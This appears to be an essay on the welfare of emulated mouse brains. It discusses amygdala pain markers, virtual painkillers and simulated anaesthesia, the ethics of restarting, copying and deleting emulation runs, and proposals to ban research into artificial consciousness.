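An overactive amygdala might frighten an emulation while barely changing the emulation's average firing rate. A disembodied emulation also can't freeze or flee as a frightened mouse would. However, its engineers can read the activity of every simulated neuron at every moment, which nobody can do in a living animal. *The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint prompted by Eon's virtual fly, claims that the question of digital suffering is moving from philosophy to measurement.

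A complete record of firing doesn't reveal which activity feels bad. Engineers would also need a neural marker of distress, a pattern of activity that researchers have tied to distress in living animals. The best-tested candidates in mice are markers of pain.

### The neurons that make pain unpleasant

Brain damage can separate the sensation of pain from its unpleasantness. A few people with damage to the basolateral amygdala can tell that something is painfully hot or sharp but don't mind it. People with damage to the part of the cortex that handles touch may struggle to locate a pain or describe its strength but still want to avoid it.

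Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2018), in *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*, looked for the neurons that make pain unpleasant for mice. They mounted a miniature microscope on each mouse's head and filmed neurons in the basolateral amygdala while the animal moved freely. They pricked a hind paw with a pin or touched it with painfully hot or cold liquid, and used a motion sensor to measure how vigorously the mouse tried to get away.

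In a typical session, the researchers could see about 117 active neurons. Around 24% responded to the pin, the heat or the cold, compared with 7% that responded to a light touch. The mouse reacted more strongly when more of the pain-responsive neurons became active. Many of these neurons also responded to other unpleasant things, such as a bitter taste, a loud noise or a puff of air in the face. Only about 6% of all the neurons, or roughly seven per session, responded exclusively to painful stimuli.

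To find out whether the neurons caused the mice's reactions, Corder and colleagues used a genetic method to make the neurons that were active during pin pricks produce an artificial receptor. They then silenced those neurons with a drug that acts on the receptor. The mice still noticed the pin and pulled the paw away as readily as before, but they tended the paw less and made less effort to escape. The researchers also put mice on a track that was painfully cold at one end and painfully hot at the other. Untreated mice soon learned to avoid the ends, while mice with the silenced neurons kept going back and stayed longer. One of the researchers told Scientific American that the mice "didn't seem to care about the stimulus."

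Silencing the neurons did not change the mice's anxiety, as measured by how much they avoided the exposed arms of a raised maze. The mice also still learned to prefer sugar water. These results support using the neurons' activity as a specific marker of pain, but they also mean an emulation could be anxious while the marker stayed low.

The team then injured a nerve in the leg, which makes mice recoil from a light touch. The pain neurons' response to light touch nearly quadrupled. Silencing the neurons removed most of the mice's aversion to touch and cold, though their paws remained oversensitive. If the tracing software had fused an emulation's touch and pain pathways, the emulation might show a similar pattern, so the marker could reveal that fault.

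However, the injury did not significantly raise the neurons' activity when nobody was touching the mouse. People with nerve injuries often have pain without being touched. If mice do too, this marker apparently doesn't detect it, and engineers watching a resting emulation could also miss it.

### Pain beyond the amygdala

Corder and colleagues think these amygdala neurons pass a signal about the unpleasantness of pain to other regions, including the cortex. They don't claim that the neurons produce the whole experience of pain. In *Distinct basolateral amygdala excitatory inputs mediate the somatosensory and aversive-affective components*, Meng, Yue and colleagues (2022) traced the sensory and unpleasant sides of pain to separate inputs to the amygdala from the insular cortex and part of the thalamus.

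Later experiments found neurons with similar effects elsewhere. In 2025, Sung Han's team at the Salk Institute in California reported that silencing a group of neurons in the thalamus made pain less unpleasant but left mice largely able to detect it. In 2026, Corder's laboratory, now at the University of Pennsylvania, published a study of the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain. The team used software to score the behaviour of mice from video and found that morphine mainly changed the behaviours associated with pain's unpleasantness. Silencing cingulate neurons that carry morphine's receptor gave similar relief, and the mice did not seem to find the treatment rewarding in itself.

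The cingulate results strengthen the case for a marker, because a drug that relieves pain in people acts on the same cells. But if several regions contribute to the unpleasantness of pain, inactivity in one of them doesn't show that an emulation is free of pain.

The effect of an amygdala neuron also depends on where its axon goes. *Modulating Neural Circuits of Pain in Preclinical Models*, a review, reports that stimulating the amygdala's connections to the prefrontal cortex made mice more sensitive to pain, while stimulating its connections to the anterior cingulate cortex made pain less unpleasant. An engineer who added up all the firing in the amygdala would mix signals with opposite effects.

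A low pain reading can even be a bad sign. According to *Pain Perception and Modulation*, another review, a pathway from the central amygdala to the brainstem suppresses pain in life-threatening situations so that the animal can respond without distraction. In 2025, a team including Nicholas Betley reported that hunger, thirst and fear all reduce the activity of a group of brainstem neurons that help sustain long-lasting pain. An emulation might therefore show little sign of pain because it was terrified, or because it lacked simulated hormones and was starving. Engineers also need markers for those states, and should interpret them alongside the pain markers.

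### Carrying a marker over to an emulation

To use the amygdala marker, engineers would have to find the corresponding neurons in the emulation. They could not find them by position, because the neurons that respond to pain are mixed in with those that respond to sugar. The pain neurons express *Rspo2*, a gene that marks neurons involved in unpleasant experiences generally, but an electron microscope does not show which genes a cell expresses.

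The most direct solution is to record neurons in the same mouse whose brain will be scanned, then find those cells in the scan. The MICrONS researchers did this for visual cortex, which lies at the brain's surface. The amygdala is much deeper, and imaging it with a microscope requires inserting a probe that destroys tissue along its path, so searching for the marker this way would damage the emulation.

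It might be better to adapt the genetic method that Corder and colleagues used to silence neurons. Researchers would prick the mouse's paw a few times, and the neurons active during the pricks would produce a protein that a later scan could detect. The scanning method would have to preserve proteins, as expansion microscopy can. The pricks would hurt the mouse a little, though probably not much more than the needle insertion that European law uses as its threshold for regulating animal experiments.

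Researchers should tag pain neurons shortly before the scan, because a list made a month before the mouse's death could be badly out of date. Of 3,223 neurons that Corder and colleagues followed across days, only 11% kept their response to painful stimuli for more than a week.

Researchers would also need to validate the marker in other living mice. It should rise when something hurts, fall when the mouse gets a painkiller, and stay low when the mouse is merely active or alert. Corder and colleagues did some of this by showing that the neurons' activity did not track ordinary exploration. But about 7% of amygdala neurons also responded when an experimenter approached without touching the paw, so some of the apparent pain response may be expectation.

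Damage to the emulation can break a marker that works in every healthy mouse. The simplest marker is a weighted sum,

$$m = \sum_i w_i r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is how far neuron $i$ fires above its resting rate, and researchers choose the weights $w_i$ to make $m$ track pain in living mice. If missing inhibition multiplies every response in the brain by ten, $m$ also rises tenfold, even if the cause is a harmless touch. That might mean great pain or only a noisy amygdala. Conversely, if the software has split the axons that carry pain signals to the amygdala, $m$ could stay near zero while the cingulate cortex responded strongly to an injury.

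A commenter in *Ethics of brain emulation*, a discussion of Sandberg's paper on the forum LessWrong, made a more general version of this point, arguing that no computation counts as suffering independently of the system around it, because the same computation could serve a different purpose in another system. Another participant thought that scientists could learn what suffering is by recording people's brains while they report it, and then look for it in other minds. The two views hardly conflict for a faithful emulation, which keeps the computation's original surroundings, but the first commenter's objection is serious for a damaged one, where those surroundings may differ.

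Engineers can partly answer this question by checking in the wiring map whether the tagged neurons still receive input from the pain pathways and still connect to the same regions as in a living mouse. This check doesn't require running the emulation, so it cannot hurt anyone. They could then activate the neurons in the emulation for a fraction of a second and compare the spread of activity with recordings from living mice. That test might cause a moment of pain, so it would be sensible to run it only after the wiring check has found no obvious fault.

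### Judging welfare without behaviour

Brain organoids present much the same problem, because they have no face, limbs or voice. In their opinion article *The welfare of brain organoids*, Browning and Veit (2023) set aside whether organoids are sentient and ask how anyone could judge the welfare of a sentient one. The methods of animal welfare science rely heavily on behaviour and bodily changes, so few of them apply to organoids.

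To find out whether an organoid can have good or bad experiences, Browning and Veit suggest looking for brain pathways that produce such experiences in humans, for chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin, and for the ability to learn from reward and punishment. A mouse emulation would have the pathways almost by definition, since engineers copy them from the mouse. The other two signs are less useful, because engineers might have left them out only as a shortcut. For example, freezing an emulation's synapses to save computing would stop it from learning, but a mouse that suddenly lost the ability to learn could presumably still be in pain.

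Browning and Veit then propose exposing an organoid to different conditions and watching which activate its pathways for pleasure or displeasure. This would work better for an emulation, because engineers know far more about a mouse brain's wiring than about an organoid's. They could start the same checkpoint in a simulated warm nest and in a bare cage and compare the markers. The comparison might show that one environment was better even if nobody knew how good or bad either was.

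The article also suggests two measures of how an organoid has fared over time. Telomeres, the caps at the ends of chromosomes, shorten faster in animals under stress, and the hippocampus tends to be smaller in animals that have had bad experiences. An emulation has no chromosomes, and its hippocampus stays the size it was in the scan unless somebody models the birth of new neurons. But researchers could take both measures from the original mouse to check whether it had been under stress before it died. If it had, they might choose a different brain to emulate.

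Browning and Veit doubt that organoids feel hunger, because organoids receive no signals from a gut or hormones from a body. Their doubt is reasonable for tissue that never belonged to an animal, but not for a copy of an adult mouse's brain, which developed with those signals. They accept that an organoid without pain sensors might have something like phantom pain if its pain pathways became active on their own. They advise looking for activity in those pathways, which is also the best advice for a disembodied emulation.

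### Three virtual painkillers

If a marker shows distress, engineers can try to relieve it instead of stopping the run. Sandberg told Ars Technica that virtual painkillers, which omit the signals for pain, might be "way better than real painkillers". A real drug reaches the whole body, takes time to act and has side effects, whereas a virtual one could act on chosen neurons from the first moment of a run. Ars Technica points out that this approach treats pain as an animal's only source of suffering. The table compares three ways to switch off distress. Its entries on what suffering would remain are inferred from living animals and people.

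| Method | What engineers change | Suffering that could remain | Research that becomes impossible or unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking pain input | They hold incoming pain signals at zero | Fear, hunger, breathlessness, and pain that starts inside the brain | How the brain responds to injury |
| Silencing unpleasantness | They switch off pain neurons in the amygdala and cingulate cortex | Fear, hunger, breathlessness, and perhaps pain through other regions | The emotional side of pain, and learning to avoid it |
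| Simulated anaesthesia | They strengthen inhibition until activity resembles an anaesthetised mouse's | Probably little, unless the method fails or feeling doesn't need the cortex | Waking behaviour, decisions and most learning |

Blocking pain input is the easiest method, and in a disembodied emulation it may only mean sending no signals into the pain pathways. If the model includes the spinal cord, engineers can choose where to block. *Neural ensembles that encode nocifensive mechanical and heat pain* (Zhang, Kupari and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of neurons in the mouse spinal cord that respond to these kinds of pain. Blocking signals between the cord and the brain would let engineers study these neurons and the reflexes they help produce without pain signals reaching the brain.

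Blocking pain input would not prevent all distress. People born unable to feel pain because of a fault in the gene *SCN9A* can still be frightened, hungry or short of breath. Blocking the input also would not relieve central pain, which is caused by damage to the brain or spinal cord.

Silencing the neurons behind pain's unpleasantness could relieve central pain, if that pain depends on the same neurons. Surgeons have cut fibres in or near the cingulate cortex of people with untreatable pain, and some said afterwards that the pain was still there but no longer bothered them. This supports the view that the silenced mice felt the pin but didn't suffer much from it. But mice can't describe what they feel, and the silenced mice may still have found the pin unpleasant but lost the drive to do anything about it.

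This method would also affect more than pain, because most neurons that respond to pain respond to other things too. When Corder and colleagues silenced them, mice new to sugar water found it more rewarding than usual. Engineers could silence only the neurons that respond to pain alone, but nobody has shown that this would be enough.

Sandberg also suggested to Live Science that researchers could leave pain systems out of the simulation. This is riskier than blocking an input, which leaves the brain as the scan recorded it. Deleting every neuron that responds to pain would remove about a quarter of the active neurons in this part of the amygdala, leaving a brain unlike that of any living mouse. The more engineers alter the brain, the less they can infer about its feelings from mice.

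Fear, hunger and breathlessness each need their own treatment. Supplying normal bodily signals should relieve hunger and breathlessness. Fear is harder to treat because its circuits overlap with those for attention and learning, and no experiment has found a small group of neurons that can be switched off to remove only fear.

### Running a model as if anaesthetised

Simulated anaesthesia would deal with all of these at once if it worked. Common anaesthetics such as propofol act largely by strengthening inhibition at synapses that use GABA. An engineer can imitate this by multiplying the strength of those synapses. Imitating ketamine would be a mistake because the drug works differently and can leave people dreaming.

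The dose is a problem in a damaged emulation, because the method relies on the synapses that the scan may have missed. In the toy network used earlier to show how a loss of inhibition amplifies activity, let the simulated drug multiply the remaining inhibition onto excitatory neurons by $a$. With a share $f$ of those synapses missing, the response to an input $h$ becomes

$$E = \frac{h}{3a(1-f) - 2}.$$

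With a perfect scan, a dose of $a = 1.5$ cuts the response to 0.4 times that of a healthy network with no drug. If 30% of the synapses are missing, the same dose leaves it at 0.87 times that level. Engineers would therefore have to increase the dose until the activity resembled that of an anaesthetised mouse, and check this in each region separately.

Anaesthesia is hard to verify, even in hospitals. In some studies, doctors have used a tightened cuff to keep a muscle-paralysing drug out of one forearm, then asked apparently unconscious patients to squeeze a hand. A minority do so, and hardly any remember it later. An emulation with its motor outputs disconnected can't move either, so its engineers couldn't infer from stillness that it was unconscious. They would have to look for signs of unconsciousness in the brain's activity, such as slow waves and a weak, local response to a test pulse.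 People who think the brainstem is enough for basic feelings would want activity there suppressed as well.

Starting a run with the emulated brain under anaesthesia and stopping before it wears off would be equivalent to a non-recovery procedure in European law. There is a good case for making this the default for a newly reconstructed brain.

### What engineers can test without distress

One objection to switching off distress is that it makes the emulation a poor copy of a mouse. Fear and pain affect what a mouse notices, remembers and chooses, so a model without them will not match recordings from an awake animal. Engineers might then wrongly adjust healthy parts of the network to make up for the difference. A drug company also couldn't test a painkiller on a model that can't feel pain.

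The objection is right about the finished product, but most early debugging has nothing to do with emotion. Engineers need to find split axons, wrong delays, missing inhibition and arithmetic errors, and many of these can be found in a model that is anaesthetised or doesn't mind pain. Much of what physiologists know about the visual cortex came from anaesthetised animals. For example, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered in anaesthetised cats that many neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles. A team could test for this in an anaesthetised mouse emulation.

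The team would eventually have to test the pain and fear circuits too. It could begin with the amygdala alone, cut off from the rest of the emulation, much as physiologists study slices of tissue in a dish. An isolated amygdala is much less likely to feel anything than a whole brain, and many of its faults would show up in how its neurons respond to artificial input. Finding faults in its connections with other regions may require a whole brain that is awake and able to suffer. By then, though, the brain would have far fewer errors, and the engineers would know which neurons to watch.

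## Restarting an emulation thousands of times

Even a team that does most of its debugging under simulated anaesthesia will have to run a mouse emulation many times, and some runs will go wrong unexpectedly. Each run might last only seconds, and the emulation would not remember it. Whether thousands of these runs add up to a serious harm depends on how engineers work and on harder questions about copies, memory and death.

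### The debugging cycle

A cycle starts when engineers load the wiring map and their chosen settings for the neurons and synapses. They then have to give every neuron a starting voltage. The scan doesn't record voltages, because the brain was dead when technicians imaged it. It also doesn't record how much transmitter each synapse had ready to release.

Modellers usually start all the neurons at their resting voltage or pick voltages at random from a plausible range. Equal voltages are more likely to cause a burst of synchronised firing at the start of the run, because neurons that start at the same voltage and receive the same input tend to reach their threshold together. In either case the network takes time to settle, and modellers commonly discard the data from this period, but the emulation still goes through it. If settling took half a second, 50,000 runs would include about seven hours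 of settling.

Next, the engineers let the model run and compare its activity with their recordings. Suppose the amygdala starts firing continuously after 12 seconds. They stop the run, trace the problem to a group of inhibitory synapses that are too weak, strengthen them and restart. If this helps, they keep the change and look for the next fault. Otherwise they undo it and try something else. Software would probably do most of this work, since a mouse brain has far more settings than people could adjust by hand.

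Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that has already emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys and now debugs a human emulation, Emma, by trial and error. Emma needs several million years of simulated processing to reach a state like dreaming or psychosis, and about another million to think coherently. Her makers then spend about ten billion more simulated years testing and adjusting her. Bradley and Saad invented these figures for illustration. But a mouse emulation would plausibly go through similar stages, from disordered to half-working, and its makers would keep restarting it after it began to work properly.

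### Pausing, deleting, restoring and copying

"Stopping" an emulation can mean several things, and they differ in what they do to it.

| Act | What the engineers do | What the emulation goes through | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Halt the run and keep its current state | Nothing, until someone resumes the run | Nobody may ever resume it |
| Deleting | Erase the current state | Nothing more from that state onwards | It loses any good future it would have had |
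| Restoring from a checkpoint | Load an earlier saved state | Another run from the same starting point | Distress may happen again |
| Running copies in parallel | Load one state on several machines | Several runs at once | All the copies may suffer before anyone notices a fault |

A pause by itself is probably harmless. *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, an essay in favour of brain preservation, describes a similar procedure that surgeons sometimes perform on people. They cool the patient's brain to 10°C for an hour, which halts all communication between the neurons, and the patient should later wake as if from ordinary anaesthesia. A paused emulation would notice even less, because no simulated time passes. But if it was panicking when the engineers paused it, it will still be panicking when they resume the run a year later.

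When engineers restart an emulation to debug it, they usually delete its current state and load an older one from a saved file, which they keep.

Running copies in parallel saves time, but the team can no longer cancel the rest if the first one panics. If it starts 100 copies together, they may all have panicked by the time anyone looks. The team could keep most of the speed by running one copy for a few seconds before starting the others.

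### Eighteen days or five years

Suppose a team restarts a mouse emulation 2,000 times a week for 26 weeks, and each run simulates 30 seconds. The total is

$$2{,}000 \times 26 \times 30\ \text{s} = 1{,}560{,}000\ \text{s},$$

or about 18 days of simulated life. If the team runs 100 copies each time, perhaps to try 100 settings at once, the total rises to about 1,806 days, or 4.9 years. A laboratory mouse usually lives for two or three years.

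These figures are invented, but reaching them wouldn't require extraordinary equipment. A model that ran at a tenth of real speed would take five minutes to simulate 30 seconds, so one machine running continuously could do just under 2,000 runs a week, allowing for loading time. A hundred machines could do almost 200,000.

Simulated life need not involve suffering. Many early runs might produce only noise, and others might be calm or anaesthetised. If one run in a hundred were distressing throughout, the 4.9 years of simulated life would include about 18 days of distress.

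Short harms add up when they are severe, though one can reasonably doubt that mild ones do. Thirty seconds of feeling suffocated is already serious for the emulation that feels it, and 52,000 episodes of it would be much worse than one. Thirty seconds of mild fright is a small thing for a mouse, and perhaps no number of such frights is as bad as a single mouse spending hours in agony. A laboratory should therefore record how bad its runs were as well as how long they lasted.

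These totals count simulated time, not computing time. Running the same pain at a tenth of the speed seems very unlikely to make it ten times worse, since the simulated neurons would fire the same number of spikes. However, the Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question whether the length of a good or bad experience should be measured objectively or as the subject experiences it.

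### Whether a copy of a pain is another pain

Adding up the runs assumes that each one contains its own experience. In *Quantity of experience* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defends this assumption for brains in exactly the same state. His view, which he calls Duplication, is that if a conscious brain exists twice, there are two streams of experience, even though they feel the same. The opposing view, Unification, is that there is only one experience, with two physical bases.

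Bostrom's simplest argument against Unification is about someone deciding whether to copy a brain in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so there is no pain-based objection to making it. He finds it implausible that torturing someone would be less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed somewhere.

Bostrom then supposes that the universe is infinite, as he thinks the cosmological evidence suggests. In such a universe, random physical processes would produce every possible human brain state somewhere. If Unification were true, we could never cause a new pain or prevent one, because every possible pain would exist anyway. He concludes that we should reject Unification, since our actions plainly affect what people experience.

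This argument is weaker than it looks, because an infinite universe is also a problem for Duplication. If there are already infinitely many pains, one more does not increase the total. Believers in Duplication can reply that the pain we cause here is still an additional pain, whatever the total, while believers in Unification can't. So the argument still favours Duplication, but it doesn't show that ethics can simply add up all the pain there is.

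Bostrom also points out that Unification would have strange consequences. A person's brain might start producing experience because it had entered a state that had never existed anywhere before, and stop two minutes later because it had returned to states that had existed before. A brain in a distant galaxy could determine whether the person's brain produced experience, without any signal passing between the two.

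The philosopher Arnold Zuboff argued for Unification with a different thought experiment. Two identical brains lie at opposite ends of an operating table and receive the same inputs while surgeons swap them piece by piece. If you are one of the brains, there is no moment at which you move, yet you end up at the other end of the table. Zuboff concluded that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about personal identity, and that however we resolve it, there could be two streams of experience throughout.

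Counting copies also requires knowing when a computer is running two of them. Bostrom imagines splitting every wire and component of a computer lengthwise. The computer becomes two only when insulation separates the halves, because each half could then respond to a different input without affecting the other. So a mouse emulation spread across 50 processors that constantly exchange signals is still one mouse, while 50 processors that each run the whole file are running 50 mice.

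### Exact repeats and near repeats

In *Replication Ethics* (2019), the physicist Adrian Kent considers a similar choice about good lives. Alice is 21 and dying, but researchers can scan her brain and emulate the rest of her life. They could run her emulated life $N$ times, or run the emulated lives of $N$ different people once each. The emulations are isolated and deterministic, and any random events come from the same prepared list, so every run of Alice's life is identical.

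Kent describes two intuitions against repeating Alice's life. Replication futility says that running it again adds nothing. Replication inferiority, which is milder, says that a repeat adds something, but less than running a different person's life would. He finds it hard to avoid feeling that a universe with a billion identical Alices is worse than one with a billion different people. He also thinks he would feel little extra gratitude if someone promised him another year of life and then promised to repeat that same year.

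Futility doesn't depend on Unification, since someone can accept that each run has its own experiences and still think the repeats have no value. Kent also gives an argument for Unification, the stronger view that the repeats are a single experience. If consciousness depends only on how information is processed, it isn't obvious why the number of machines processing it should matter. One could even count a single computer as several by imagining each wire divided into strands. Bostrom's insulation test is a good reply to the point about wires, since the strands of an ordinary wire can't act independently.

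Kent sees no good reason to treat runs in series differently from runs in parallel, provided that they all finish. For the mouse, futility would then apply to the 52,000 restarts as well as to the 100 copies. If every run were identical, the half-year of debugging would contain 30 seconds of morally relevant experience under futility and 4.9 years under the other view.

Engineers have little reason to repeat a run exactly, because a deterministic program would give the same result. Instead, they change a setting or the random seed, which is the number from which a program generates its random values. Changing the seed alters the timing of spikes across the brain, but the emulation might still panic in much the same way. Changing a setting can have a larger effect, so that the same starting state might lead to calm if inhibition is stronger or to a seizure if it is weaker.

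Kent argues that if exact repeats of a life add no value, near repeats can add only a little. Suppose that each of Alice's lives contains a brief glitch, such as a slightly different shade of red. It would be odd if this glitch gave an otherwise worthless repeat the full value of a new life. Kent shows that any general rule would need a measure of how different two lives are, and admits that he has none.

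The same continuity can also support the opposite conclusion. Laboratory mice of an inbred strain are genetically almost identical and live in matching cages. If a researcher shocks two of them, nobody thinks the second mouse's pain hardly counts because it resembles the first's. If very similar pains each count in full, and tiny differences can't matter much, then exactly repeated pains should count nearly in full too. Kent asks whether the lives of two worker ants, or two sheep, are really so different. For most people, their similarity is probably a reason to doubt futility rather than to care less about sheep.

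Kent's intuitions also concern good lives, and they are less convincing when applied to suffering. He favors running different people partly because variety makes a universe more interesting, but nobody would want a greater variety of torments. Another reason is fairness, since it seems unjust to give Alice every extra life and others none. But fairness counts against extending his view to pain, because giving all the pain to one mouse seems no better than spreading it among several.

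*Law without law* (2017) tries to derive physics from what observers should expect to experience next. It replaces simple counting with the question of whether torturing a simulated observer increases someone's probability of suffering. This is a serious alternative, but it depends on a theory too ambitious for a laboratory to rely on.

Duplication seems more likely to be right than its rivals, at least for pain. Even a laboratory that gives futility a 20% chance should expect about 80% of the full total, or nearly four years in this example.

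### Whether stopping a run harms the emulation

A programme of 52,000 restarts also involves 52,000 stops. BioEdge asks whether an emulated animal is really dead if identical copies of it remain. Sandberg told Live Science that death is bad because it may involve suffering and always involves "the irreversible stopping of experience and identity." An emulation restored from a backup loses only what has happened since the backup. He calls this a partial death and says it doesn't seem as bad as an ordinary one.

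Schwitzgebel, in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, treats this as a matter of degree. He imagines a conscious robot, Shriya, who dies in a parachuting accident and returns from a backup made five months earlier. She has perhaps lost no more than a person with amnesia. If her last backup dated from when she was five years old, the loss would be much more like death. By this measure, a mouse emulation that goes back to a checkpoint after 30 seconds has lost almost nothing.

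According to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), some supporters of brain emulation believe that every branch immediately becomes a distinct person, and that ending it is death. On that view, each restart kills someone, even if a nearly identical individual is started from a backup a moment later. European limits on reusing laboratory animals don't specify whether each run would count as a new mouse.

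The computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes nearly the opposite view of human emulations in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He objects to destroying anything valuable and irreplaceable, so he would treat deleting the last copy of an emulation as murder, but deleting one of several copies as property damage at worst. He considers it an advantage that this view requires no theory of consciousness, but for the same reason a laboratory can't use it to determine whether a run was painful. The view would also protect the last copy of a mouse brain that cost $100 million to map, because that copy would be hard to replace whether or not it could feel anything.

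A more common view among philosophers, for which Bradley and Saad cite Thomas Nagel, is that death harms an animal by depriving it of the good things it would otherwise have had. Applying this view means asking what would have happened if the engineers had let the run continue. On this view, stopping benefits an emulation that is panicking and can't be calmed, because continuing would only mean more panic, but it harms one that is asleep in a warm simulated nest.

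So stopping runs is a minor concern early in a programme, when runs are short and many are bad. It matters more once the emulation works well enough to enjoy its life. Bradley and Saad note that Emma's makers might defend deleting her by saying her existence was worse than death, but they could hardly use this to excuse having made it that bad. Similarly, the makers of a damaged mouse emulation may be right to end a bad run, but that doesn't justify having started it.

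On the deprivation view, an endless pause is also about as bad as deletion, because an emulation that stays on a disk forever gets none of the good future it could have had. According to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg has asked whether to terminate emulations with lives not worth living or store them indefinitely. A stored emulation might later be repaired, but someone might also run it unrepaired.

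### Why it matters more for a monkey

The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks that the deprivation view leaves something out. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), he argues that how much death harms an individual also depends on how strongly it is connected to its future, through things such as memories, plans and lasting desires. A simple way to write this is

$$H = \sum_t c_t\, g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the good that the animal would have had in year $t$, and $c_t$ is the strength of its connection to that year, from 0 to 1.

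Suppose that an adult mouse has a year and a half left to live and a monkey has 15 years, and that each year would be equally good. The monkey then loses ten times as much by dying. If the mouse's connection to its future is 0.1 and the monkey's is 0.5, multiplying by the years lost gives a harm of 0.15 for the mouse and 7.5 for the monkey, which is 50 times as much. The numbers are invented, but it is plausible that the monkey's connection is stronger. A mouse can remember for months where it was hurt, but there is little evidence that it looks far ahead. Monkeys keep up relationships with particular companions for years, so a monkey's present concerns are tied to its future in more ways.

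McMahan's view also avoids the odd result that deleting a contented mouse emulation could be worse than killing a living monkey. This could follow if only the lost good counted, because an emulation need not age and the mouse might run for a thousand years. McMahan also counts the mouse's connection to its future. It would have almost no connection to the later centuries, so they add very little.

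A mouse's weak connection to its future makes its death less harmful, but it doesn't make its pain less important, because the mouse feels the pain now. A laboratory should therefore worry mostly about what happens to mouse emulations during the runs. With monkey emulations it should also worry about ending them, especially if it has let one live for months and form attachments. Rolling such a monkey back to its first day would destroy what it had learned about its companions, and any companions that the engineers did not roll back would find that it no longer knew them.

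### What a reset removes

A reset returns every voltage, chemical level and synapse to its saved value, so it removes any memory of the run, along with any dread of the next one. A living mouse that gets a shock in a particular box will freeze the next time someone puts it there, even before another shock. An emulation restored to a state saved before it first entered the box will react as if the box were new, even on the thousandth run.

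Frequent restarts would also prevent learned helplessness. In 1967, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave dogs electric shocks they could not stop. Many of the dogs later didn't try to escape shocks they could have avoided by jumping over a low barrier. Dogs that had been able to switch off the earlier shocks escaped normally. An emulation without a body can't stop any unpleasant signal, so a long run might have a similar effect on it if its synapses can change.

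Forgetting a pain doesn't change the fact that it hurt. Doctors sometimes give patients the sedative midazolam, which can prevent them from forming memories. If a patient screamed throughout an operation and remembered nothing the next day, we would still think that something terrible had happened. Likewise, if an emulation panics in each of a thousand runs, every panic matters, even if each restart erases its memory of the one before.

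A reset can even make things worse, because it also removes whatever the animal has got used to. Suppose that a harmless noise frightens a living mouse, and that each repetition frightens it 20% less than the one before. However often the noise comes, the total fear never exceeds five times the first fright, since

$$1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.8} = 5.$$

Resetting an emulation after each harm is kinder if the harm would get worse with repetition, but crueller if the animal would get used to it. A living mouse gets used to a repeated noise, while an emulation that is reset after each noise is as frightened every time as it was the first time. With shocks, the reset emulation may suffer less than a living mouse, which would come to dread them.

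Resetting an emulation doesn't erase what the original mouse learned before its death, because the emulation's wiring preserves it. Resets also remove evidence of harm. Keepers often discover that something has hurt a living animal because it behaves differently afterwards, but a restored emulation shows no after-effects. Unless the laboratory logs the neural activity, nobody will be able to tell later how bad the runs were.

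### A checkpoint saved during distress

A checkpoint records the state of every neuron in an emulation at the moment of saving. If the emulation was terrified at that moment, every run that starts from the checkpoint starts in terror. The engineers may never see the cause, because whatever frightened the emulation happened before the checkpoint was saved.

Suppose the terror takes 20 seconds to fade after each restart. In 52,000 runs of 30 seconds, the emulation would then be terrified for

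$$52{,}000 \times 20\ \text{s} = 1{,}040{,}000\ \text{s},$$

or about 12 of the 18 days. With 100 copies of each run, the figure is 3.3 years. If the terror took longer than 30 seconds to fade, it would fill every run from start to finish, and the engineers might come to regard it as the model's normal activity.

This could easily happen by accident. Programmers often set software to save its state when something goes wrong, so that they can reproduce the fault. In an emulation, that may well be the moment of greatest distress. If an engineer starts from such a checkpoint, runs the emulation for ten seconds and saves again, the new checkpoint may contain the same fear, and so may the ones that colleagues make from it.

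A laboratory can prevent much of this cheaply. In a simple model with fixed synapses, only a few numbers per neuron change during a run, so a complete state for 70 million neurons might take up about two gigabytes. Engineers could save the state every simulated second, check the activity for signs of distress, and restart only from calm states. They could also record which saved state each new one came from, so that if one turned out to be bad, they could withdraw everything descended from it.

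Emma's makers choose her starting moods for profit. They find that she does paperwork best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday, so they keep returning her to that state. Engineers could use the same method to benefit an emulated mouse by starting every run just after it has woken in a warm nest. This wouldn't guarantee a calm run. If the engineers change the emulation's settings after saving that state, the state may not suit the new settings, and the mismatch could set off a burst of activity.

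Engineers would still sometimes need to study the moment when a fault appeared, but they can often do so from a record of the spikes, without running the emulation again. At an average of five spikes a second, 70 million neurons produce about 10.5 billion spikes in 30 seconds, or around 84 gigabytes at eight bytes each. *Consciousness of simulations and uploads*, a discussion on LessWrong, compares a brain that someone resets and runs again with one whose neurons replay a log and ignore their inputs. The brain that runs again should have the same experience as before. The replay copies the pattern of firing but not its causes, so it isn't an emulation, and functionalists have much less reason to think that it feels anything. Engineers who need to examine an episode of panic repeatedly should therefore use the recording.

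## Which conditions would rule out running an emulation

Starting from calm checkpoints and keeping runs short reduces the harm that debugging can do, but some runs may be bad enough that nobody should start them. Philosophers who write about conscious machines, few of whom were considering mice, disagree about which runs these are. Their proposals range from a worldwide ban to case-by-case precautions.

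### A ban until 2050

In his 2009 book *The Ego Tunnel*, Thomas Metzinger compared the first conscious machines to human infants engineered to have cognitive and emotional deficits. No ethics committee would let anyone create such infants. He thought the machines, too, would have defects they could feel and nobody to lobby for them. The comparison fits well with a mouse emulation whose defects have been only partly corrected.

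Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues that nobody should risk adding to the world's suffering without very good reasons. Conscious machines might outnumber people, so the added suffering could be enormous and impossible to reverse. Nobody can calculate the risk, because there is no good theory of consciousness or of suffering in nonliving things, and he considers it unethical to run a risk of that size blindly. The ban could end early or be extended, depending on what researchers learn.

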